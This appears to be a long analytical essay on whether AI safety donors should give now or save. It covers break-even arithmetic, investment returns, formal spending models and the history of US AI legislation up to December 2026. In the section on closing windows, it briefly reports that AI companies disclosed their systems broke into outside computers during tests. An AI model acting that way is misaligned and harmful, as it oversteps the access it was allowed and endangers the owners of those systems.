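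Several moderate reductions can combine into a large one. Suppose an opportunity has a 70% chance of surviving, late work keeps 60% of its value, and influence costs 1.5 times as much later. Surviving leverage is then 28%, and with G = 2 and s = 0.5, waiting is slightly better. If influence costs twice as much, surviving leverage is 21% and spending now is better. Nobody can forecast k that precisely, so a result close to 1 gives a donor little reason to prefer either course.

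Waiting can also do harm when the opportunity will still be there later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which looks more valuable if advanced AI is further off but will probably take a long time. If a donor starts late, q may still be close to 1 but d may already be low.

### What the savings might earn

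*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher estimate than the tenfold to hundredfold gain in Forethought's podcast. It estimates that a donor who invests very skilfully, very aggressively and free of tax until superintelligence arrives could multiply their share of world wealth by 400. The estimate is based on AI companies' share of world wealth rising from about 4% today to 60%, a 15-fold gain for the average AI investment. The remaining factor of about 27 would have to come from borrowing to invest more and from picking better companies. The post's author admits that they haven't justified the figure. Commenters replied that the best funds can't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, and that borrowing can wipe out an investor whose forecast is only slightly wrong.

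The post also cites two AI hedge funds that had recently grown about fivefold in a year. One of them, Situational Awareness, nearly collapsed in July 2026, when AI shares fell and banks demanded more security for their loans. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. These figures imply that a dollar invested in January had grown to about $5.39 by the end of June and fallen to $1.89 by the end of September.

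The wider market for AI shares fell in the autumn. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, lost a quarter of its value over October and November (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It ended November 35.5% below its June record, though still up 33% on the year. It fell 12.25% on November 5 (International Business Times, 2026, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*) and 6.4% on December 4, a day after climbing back above 10,000 points (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). Someone who bought at the June peak needed a 55% rise from the end of November to break even, and a 15-fold rise to have ten times the original sum.

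Anthropic's shareholders did far better. The company was worth $380 billion in mid-February (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*) and began trading on November 19 at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its value almost quadrupled in nine months, although each share probably gained less because the company also issued new shares to raise money. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while US indexes stood at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). But savers who start now can't buy at February's price. A tenfold gain from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion, and a hundredfold gain would make it worth $150 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year.

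People disagree about how much weight to give a strong record of past returns. In the comments on *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, a reader thought 50% to 100% a year reasonable for AI funds, which would make G between 3.4 and 8 after three years. The post's author generally assumes 5% after inflation, which makes G about 1.16, and replied that prices should already reflect a strong record. Shares that did especially well for three to five years have tended to trail the market afterwards. This is a good reply to anyone who simply extends the record, but it is weaker against the reader's other argument, that AI and its suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital and could come to make up most of it, because that argument implies that current prices are wrong.

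For a three-year wait, G = 2 seems a reasonable central guess, though even that requires growth of 26% a year. A donor should also work out the answer for G = 1, since the fall in 2026 shows how easily an investor can lose a year's gains just before needing the money.

Using an average G can give the wrong answer, even when the average is correct, because G and leverage tend to move in opposite directions. When AI companies soar in value, other donors get richer and each dollar matters less. Suppose a boom and a slower path are equally likely. In the boom, savings grow 18-fold and 2% of today's leverage survives. On the slower path, savings double and 20% survives. Multiplying growth by surviving leverage gives 18 × 0.02 = 0.36 in the boom and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 on the slower path. The average is 0.38, and multiplying it by an A of 1.98 gives 0.75, which favors spending now. Multiplying the average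 G of 10 by the average surviving leverage of 11%, and then by A, would give 2.2 and wrongly favor waiting.

The same reasoning favours spreading investments. *Most donors get risk wrong*, published in August 2026, notes that many people with AI wealth hold it in a single stock and advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants.

### When other donors grow richer too

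High returns help a saver less if other donors earn them too. Manifund argues this with a simple model in which a donor's impact is proportional to the donor's share of all philanthropic funding. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of a $2 billion pool. If that donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown tenfold too, because it is also in AI stocks. The donor's $10 billion will then be 1% of a $1 trillion pool, a fiftieth of the share the donor would have had this year.

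The pool has grown 500-fold, so k = 500 and G ÷ k = 0.02. Even if AI doubles what each dollar buys, waiting achieves 4% of what giving now would. The tenfold return cancels out because it multiplies the donor's money and everyone else's alike. The remaining fiftyfold increase comes from new donors starting to give, and higher returns cannot offset it.

The size of this increase is the weakest part of the arithmetic. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* estimates that all the money that will ever be available for AI safety philanthropy is worth more than $100 billion in today's terms, but in Manifund's example, donors give $100 billion every year before any growth. If they gave $10 billion a year instead, the pool would be five times today's $2 billion. Waiting would then achieve about 40% of what giving now does, so spending now would still be better, but by a much smaller margin.

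The same post's figures for yearly giving favor saving instead. It puts giving to AI safety nonprofits at $1.6 billion in 2026, growing 1.6-fold a year, while investments double each year. After three years, yearly giving would be 4.1 times as large and the saver's money eight times as large, so the saver's share would almost double. But the post warns that giving may speed up. Transformer reported that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so some of the new money became available months before spring 2027.

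The argument also requires new donors to fund the same work. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) makes an earlier version of the argument about a single charity. Suppose others will give the charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 can split it evenly between the years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's total, raising it from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but only 1% to next year's. Organisations take time to expand, so the charity can probably use the money better now. A commenter pointed out that someone who supports pausing AI shouldn't expect much help from Anthropic's wealth. The same applies to other governance work that AI companies dislike. For such work, k depends more on how much opponents spend than on how much allies give.

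Finally, impact may not follow funding share. It does in a contest that the bigger spender tends to win, and for a small donor if doubling total funding halves what the next dollar achieves, as one estimate for AI safety nonprofits suggests. If doubling cut the next dollar's effect by only 30%, Manifund's 500-fold growth would make k about 24.5. With G = 10 and A = 1.98, the result would be 0.81, so spending now would be only narrowly better than saving.

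*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* expects enormous returns but still rates extra grants today above saving. It estimates that another $1 billion for existing AI safety nonprofits would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. The same sum, invested and then spent on computing power during the intelligence explosion, would lower it by 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 with better investing. The author calls these figures very unstable, and they concern AI safety nonprofits in general. Still, they show that someone can expect an extremely high G and want to give more now.

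### A model of the whole budget

The break-even rule applies to one dollar at a time, while Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built the fullest formal model of how quickly to spend an entire fund. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. In their model, one funder controls all the money for AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence, which includes most governance work, means control over how others develop AGI, through personal connections or by passing policy.

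With their best-guess inputs, the yearly change in each stock is:

- Money: rM − x − y
- Research: x^0.3 − 0.03R
- Influence: c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence. The funder spends x on research and y on influence, and the remaining money earns the return r. Doubling yearly spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. Doubling the existing stock of influence makes new spending on influence 23% more productive. Without new spending, influence halves in 2.8 years and research in about 23.

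The factor c represents competition and is the model's closest equivalent to k. It was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02, when influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015. For someone who waited from 2022 until c fell to 0.02, k would be 30.

Cook and Corlouer measure preparedness by combining research and influence, each of which can partly replace the other. In their model, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly while preparedness is low, then steeply, then slowly again. They use a computer to search for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over possible AGI arrival dates. The table gives the resulting average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

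| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The money divides about evenly between research and influence, though spending on influence drops more sharply after 2030, probably because competition has made influence expensive by then. In most cases the best schedule scores 5% to 15% higher than spending only the fund's returns. Fast spending can also be best when AGI is expected around 2050, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence fades or becomes more expensive quickly. People who think that good rules are essential and that opponents are organising hold roughly these beliefs.

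Cook and Corlouer also tested a last-minute alarm, after which the funder knows that AGI is close and when it will arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the fund in the final six months raised their measure of success by 36%, and also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. Yet they expected that doubling research spending after the alarm would add less than 4% to new research, because only a few people inside the leading company may be able to do useful work, and companies may shut outsiders out. MacAskill and Davidson, by contrast, expect that period to offer some of the best bargains in philanthropy. Much of the dispute over saving depends on how much money can achieve in such a period, which nobody has yet observed.

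### What has changed since 2022

Many of the model's inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI risk, from a community whose wealth they estimated at $32.3 billion. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks. Even so, the 2026 estimates of the money for AI safety are at least 10 times their $4 billion. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with 10 times as much money should spend at a much higher rate, because it can reach the steep part of the curve sooner.

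Expected dates for AGI have also moved closer. They cited a forecasting site whose median date was 2040, and their short case was 2030, which in 2022 left eight years to prepare. A donor who expects AGI in 2030 now has about four years, so even spending at the 25% to 35% in the table may be too slow.

They assumed that money would grow by 20% a year at first and 8.5% eventually, far less than today's savers hope for. Lower growth reduced the best spending rate, which is surprising because a higher G favours waiting in the break-even rule. But that rule takes later leverage as given. In the model, growth makes the whole community richer, and a community that expects to be rich gains less from each dollar it saves. Manifund's argument relies on the same effect.

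The model's standard version sets A to 1, meaning that AI does not make research or influence cheaper. This is the most important gap for anyone saving to buy AI labour, though Cook and Corlouer didn't expect it to matter much, and suggested representing AI help as a high return on spending after the alarm. They thought the model's biggest weakness was leaving out research by people outside the community. It also leaves out the possibility that policy could delay AGI, an omission that probably makes governance work look less valuable than it is.

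The 35% figure is less certain than the general conclusion that funders were spending too slowly. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent only five minutes guessing some of them. A month after publication, Cook reran the model allowing for uncertainty in nearly all of them. The best fixed rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates lie between MacAskill's figure of about 1.7% a year and Manifund's 10% to 17% in the 2026 debate.

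In Cook and Corlouer's alternative model, where the funder turns money, skills and trust into direct work that fades quickly, spending oddly peaks after the most likely date of AGI. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether that was reason enough to reject the model. Spending peaks this late because Cook and Corlouer assume that the community's resources grow by 40% a year at first, faster than the chance of AGI declines. A forecast of very fast growth can therefore justify saving money past the date when AGI is most likely to arrive.

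### Older and newer models

An older model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower spending rates. The funder decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. With AGI expected around 2050, the best rate peaks at 3% a year, and with AGI expected in ten years it is 5%. For a similar wait, Cook and Corlouer found 25% to 35%. One likely reason is that the older model counts money left over after AGI as useful. In an earlier draft without that assumption, the funder spent a much larger percentage each decade, and sometimes everything. A donor's view of what money can do after AGI may therefore matter as much as when they expect AGI.

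The newest model, in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, dates from May 2026 and is much simpler. The donor wants to give equal amounts each year until AI transforms the world, but doesn't know when that will be. If it is equally likely to happen in five years or in ten, the donor spreads half the budget over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the total a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a range of dates centred on seven years, the donor gives about 20% of the starting sum in the first year and less each year after that.

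The model starts by assuming equal yearly giving, which was chosen for a donor who can't tell whether early or late money does more good, so it can't show which does. It also leaves out investment returns. None of the three models, as published, accounts for AI cutting the cost of governance work, so a donor counting on cheap AI labour can't take a spending rate from any of them and has to estimate q, d and k separately for each kind of opportunity.

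## Legislation

Legislation offers the best evidence for estimating q, the chance that an opportunity survives the wait, and k, the rise in the price of influence. Legislatures publish their votes, and economists have followed hundreds of narrow wins and defeats for decades. The record on AI goes back only to 2023, but campaigners, politicians and industry allies have already said several times that a chance to act was about to pass, and it is possible to check what happened next.

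### Whether laws last and defeated ones return

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that US voters had decided since 1900 in referendums where the result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. The outcome of such a close vote is largely luck, so the measures that barely passed should otherwise resemble the ones that barely failed. If more of those that passed are in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

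A century after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap was also more than 40 points after 20 and 40 years. Many defeated measures passed on a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades. Few came up again after that.

A narrow defeat therefore roughly halves a policy's long-run chance of being in force. The effect of a donor's absence depends on who else is involved. If the sponsors will keep trying anyway, winning one vote raises the chance that the policy is in force later by about 40 percentage points. If nobody else would have run a campaign, Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful one raises that chance by about 60 points.

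Charities that evaluate policy work have typically assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. On Freitas-Groff's figures, a win probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in force. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within a decade can't count most of those years, but can still expect a law passed in 2027 to be in force in 2031.

The same donor should worry more about how slowly defeated measures return. Suppose 40% of them pass within 20 years, with the same share of the remaining measures passing each year. About 5% would have passed after two years and 12% after five. If the 40% passed within ten years instead, the figures would be 10% and 23%.

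But q is the chance of another opportunity, which is higher than the chance of another win. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same design to local votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passed. So about half of narrow defeats led to another vote, or fewer if some towns voted several times.

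AI proposals may return faster than this because interest in AI is rising. Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people lose interest after the vote and nobody reopens the question. Policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote lasted somewhat less well. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, as Pierson's theory of increasing returns would suggest. Opponents are therefore more likely to reopen AI laws, and supporters to revive defeated bills. In Congress, Freitas-Groff found, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

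### From the 2023 warnings to the first state laws

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, asked AI companies in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to act on AI before the risks became real. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, talked of legislation within months.

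Congress passed no such law. In May 2024 Schumer's bipartisan working group published a policy roadmap instead of a bill. President Biden had issued an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report on the training of their largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A presidential order is much easier to undo than a statute, so the lesson for legislation is limited. Still, a donor who had helped to win that order had achieved little by the time Trump took office.

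The most serious attempt of this period was California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to catastrophic harm. Both chambers passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

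Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. In between, a group of experts that Newsom had convened published recommendations, and the new bill followed them closely. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. It also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require yearly outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

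New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to bring most of it into line with SB 53. The agreement also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Supporters of SB 1047 therefore lost a year and most of the bill's strongest provisions to the veto. In the break-even rule, q turned out to be 1, and d, the share of the value left when the work comes late, was well below 1. California has since restored a little of what was lost. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

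This quick return should give savers little reassurance. The proposal came back because Wiener still wanted it and advocacy groups had kept the staff and allies they gained in the first fight. If every donor had saved after the veto, q would have been lower. A donor who expects defeated bills to return is partly relying on other people to pay for bringing them back.

### Five attempts to override the states

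State laws matter more while Congress fails to act, so their opponents sought preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI regulation. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain if it is to pass by a simple majority. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee responded by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding from a federal broadband programme. Senators then tried to negotiate a five-year version, but the deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

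The defeat of the ten-year ban on state AI laws may be the most valuable win AI safety advocates have had in Congress, since the ban would have lasted until 2035. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law within six months of the vote. But a donor can't credit the whole result to AI safety money, because the coalition also included governors, child-safety campaigners and Republican senators who wanted to protect their own states' laws.

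The victory lasted about four months. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating preemption language. Their leaders hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December. Days later, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order has less force than a statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

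The White House again sought preemption from Congress in March 2026, as part of a national policy framework. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years. They argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that a law must be bipartisan to last. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late July, Obernolte and Trahan had a bill before the House, the FRONTIER Act, which also included preemption.

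Temporary preemption can outlast its original term. In testimony supporting a moratorium, the policy analyst Adam Thierer cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restricted state taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept renewing the act and made it permanent in 2016. Even without renewal, a three-year ban starting in 2027 would cover almost all of the time that matters to a donor who expects the decisive period of AI development to end by 2030.

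Opponents of preemption had to win every fight because its supporters needed to win only once. If opponents had an 80% chance of winning each of five independent fights, their chance of winning all five would have been 0.8^5, or about 33%. Saved money can't help with a fight that is already over, so such defensive work is among the strongest cases for spending early.

But the defeats also led the other side to ask for less. The ban shrank from ten years to five in the failed Senate deal, then to three in the Obernolte and Trahan draft. In December 2026 Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it wouldn't preempt stronger state laws.

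### What became of the closing windows

People on both sides of these fights warned that time was running out. In August 2025, *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* (Kauffman, 2025) reported that policy veterans saw rare alignment in Washington and did not expect it to last. In March 2026, *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong* (Longe, 2026) urged Congress to adopt the White House framework while it briefly had the chance. That September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

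| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Blumenthal: Congress must act before the risks become real | Congress passed no law on the most capable models, but members proposed much stronger bills in 2026 |
| August 2025 | Kauffman: a rare alignment will not last | It ended with the 2026 midterms, which made a stronger law likelier |
| March 2026 | Longe: the window for the White House framework is narrow | Congress didn't adopt it, and the party promoting preemption lost both chambers |
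| September 2026 | Everett and Gold: the window before the midterms is nearly shut | It shut, and a larger one opened seven weeks later |

Most of these warnings were right about the Congress then sitting. They did badly as predictions about AI legislation in general, because each lost chance led to another, and the latest is the best so far for supporters of strong safety rules. Longe's warning holds up best, since the chance of passing a light federal law that overrides the states did shrink, which gave supporters of strong rules an opportunity.

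Four cases are too few to support a firm rule, and luck helped. Lau and colleagues describe a September in which AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into outside computers during tests, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic went viral, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a slower pace of development. Nobody could have counted on these events in 2024. The delay also had a drawback, because companies trained several generations of models without any federal safety law.

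A bill's prospects can also change faster than a donor can make a grant. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Four days later the Republican leader, John Thune, said guardrails for the most advanced models made sense (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Only organisations that already had money and staff could have done anything useful in those 19 days.

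### Congress in December 2026

The outgoing Congress is unlikely to settle how to regulate AI. It is now in its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. Senator John Kennedy, who wants companies to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems, told Everett and Gold in September that an AI bill would probably be impossible even in this session. Republican senators had also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the session to force through their own bill, but *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) judged in October that none of the main proposals would pass this year. A possible exception is the annual defence bill, to which members are trying to add tighter controls on exports of AI chips.

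Every bill that hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets in January, so the December drafts are mainly meant to influence the next Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

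This revives an idea from 2023. At the hearing where Blumenthal gave his warning, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licensing powerful models. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. Congress then made no progress on licensing for three years. None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws, which a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Senate leaders in September to protect.

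Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks reaching 60 votes will be easier than before and expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027.

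The president can still veto a bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need the support of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump said in September that the administration would not hinder the industry in any way. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that the veto will push Congress towards lighter rules.

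Hashim suggests that Trump might sign a stronger bill because the election defeat could lead to a change of advisers, and AI companies may soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. The administration has also already moved some way in that direction. Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach to approving models into law, and that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Trump could sign a bill that resembles existing policy and still call it light regulation. The bill might have to include preemption, which Thierer considers essential to any deal. Hashim expects the final bill to include preemption in a narrower form.

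Democrats may also fail to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that the Democrats who won in November are very different from one another and have little consensus on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders are already resisting a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party can't wait until 2028. If it does wait, the next opportunity may come with a new president in January 2029, about when some savers hope to start buying AI labour.

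If Hashim is right about the timing, most Anthropic shareholders still won't be able to sell freely during the first round, so donors with cash now can't count on those shareholders to fund it. Saving may look better at the state level. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, and many legislatures meet every year, so a donor who misses one session can usually try the next.

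### Computing thresholds as an early rule that may age badly

Several early AI laws define which models they cover by the computing power used in training. Biden's order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use a threshold of 10^26 operations, sometimes combined with a company's revenue or the cost of training. This measure is practical because developers know a model's figure before training ends, the figure is hard to dispute, and the threshold excludes small companies that couldn't afford to build a dangerous model in 2024.

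Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years and 4 × 10^23 in five. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss models trained with these smaller amounts, even though they could do what had worried its drafters. As companies' training budgets grow, the law would also start to cover ordinary models that nobody regards as dangerous. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

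Supporters of thresholds reply that a law can allow its threshold to be updated. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its computing threshold from 2027. SB 53 only requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass them. Freitas-Groff's work suggests this difference matters, because legislators tend to lose interest once a law has passed. An agency with its own authority can act when nobody else is paying attention, though companies can also lobby it in private.

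Early drafting therefore carries a risk, because d in the break-even rule could exceed 1 if a law written in 2029 would be much better than one written in 2027. An adjustable clause reduces that advantage of waiting.

### Estimates for q and k

The opportunity to shape the first comprehensive federal law on frontier models deserves its own estimate, because later Congresses will mostly amend that law. The opportunity closes when the law passes, so q is the chance that no such law has passed. For the Congress that sits until January 2029, a reasonable guess is a 50% to 80% chance that a serious bill reaches the president and a 60% to 80% chance that it then becomes law. Multiplying these gives a 30% to 64% chance of a law within two years, so q after two years is between 0.36 and 0.70, with a middle value of about 0.55. If this Congress doesn't pass a law, the chance that a later one does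 by the end of 2031 is perhaps 50% to 70%. That reduces q after five years to between 0.11 and 0.35, with a middle value of about 0.22.

State bills, federal amendments and annual defence bills recur more often. Since 2023, three large AI proposals (California's safety rules, federal licensing and preemption) have failed and returned within about three years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count and gives (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80%. The land referendums suggest a figure nearer 50%, but attention to AI is growing. A fair range for q is 0.70 to 0.95 after two years and 0.60 to 0.90 after five. The five-year range is lower because a federal law might by then have overridden the states.

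The evidence on k is weaker. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the price of influence rose by about 7.6% a year between 2015 and 2022, which would make k 1.16 after two years and 1.44 after five. The contest has since become much more expensive. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million in 2026. If the price of influence doubled with every two-year election cycle, k would be 2 after two years and about 5.7 after five. A growth rate halfway between these two would make k about 1.5 after two years and 2.9 after five. But k could also stay near 1, because more than half of the super PAC money came from groups that want stricter rules, and companies may oppose regulation less after losing.

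The table combines these ranges, with middle values in brackets. Surviving leverage here is q ÷ k, assuming late work loses none of its value.

| Opportunity | Wait | q | k | Surviving leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First federal law on frontier models | 2 years | 0.36–0.70 (0.55) | 1–2 (1.5) | 18%–70% (37%) |
| First federal law on frontier models | 5 years | 0.11–0.35 (0.22) | 1–5.7 (2.9) | 2%–35% (8%) |
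| State laws and later federal amendments | 2 years | 0.70–0.95 (0.85) | 1–2 (1.5) | 35%–95% (57%) |
| State laws and later federal amendments | 5 years | 0.60–0.90 (0.75) | 1–5.7 (2.9) | 11%–90% (26%) |

Savings that double every three years grow 1.59-fold in two years and 3.17-fold in five. If AI can take over a tenth of the work at a hundredth of the cost, spending now is better than saving if less than 57% of today's leverage remains after two years, or less than 28% after five. If AI can take over half the work, the thresholds fall to 32% and 16%.

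At the middle values, spending now is better for the first federal law in every case except a two-year wait for work that AI could do half of, where saving is slightly better. For state laws and amendments, spending and saving are about equally good when people have to do nearly all the work, and saving is better when AI can do half of it. The ranges are wide enough to reverse most of these answers. If a delayed state law kept only half its value, as someone who much preferred SB 1047 to SB 53 might expect, surviving leverage after two years would fall from 57% to 28%, and spending now would be better even for work that AI could do half of.

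## Elections and campaign money

The law sets election dates years ahead, and money that arrives after polling day can't change the result. The winners then hold office for a fixed term, whereas campaigners can revive a defeated bill in any session. Representatives elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2029, and most of the senators elected with them until January 2033. If companies automate AI research in those years, these politicians will help decide whether and how to regulate it. The law also caps gifts to candidates for each election, and a donor can't carry an unused allowance forward.

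### What the law lets a donor give

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits on federal campaign money. The table gives the main limits for individuals, taken from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Recipient | Limit for one individual |
|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election |
| A political action committee (PAC) that gives to candidates | $5,000 a year |
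| A party's state and local committees, combined | $10,000 a year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| Each of a national party's special accounts, such as the one for recounts | $132,900 a year |
| A super PAC | None |

Contribution limits apply separately to primary and general elections, so a donor could give one candidate $7,000 over the cycle that ended on November 3, 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Bell and Sanfilippo, lawyers at Hogan Lovells, expect the limits to be next adjusted for inflation in early 2027. A gift made after an election normally counts towards the candidate's next one. According to the FEC, a campaign can accept money for a past election only to pay off debts from that election. So someone who gave a candidate nothing in 2026 can't make up for it by giving $14,000 in 2028.

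Capped donations to candidates are the clearest example of an opportunity that savings can't buy back, but the sums are small. A donor who had given the maximum to one candidate for each of the 435 House seats and 35 Senate seats contested in 2026 would have spent about $3.3 million. For someone with $1 billion, that barely affects the decision to save. The cap matters more to a group of ordinary donors. Five hundred people giving $7,000 each can give a campaign $3.5 million, more than any billionaire could legally give it. Campaigns can also buy more advertising with this money than a super PAC could, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election.

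Gifts to parties became more useful on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The caps on gifts to parties remain, but the decision significantly changes how parties may use the money, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. However, a party will use the money to win seats and may not care whether the winners want strict AI rules.

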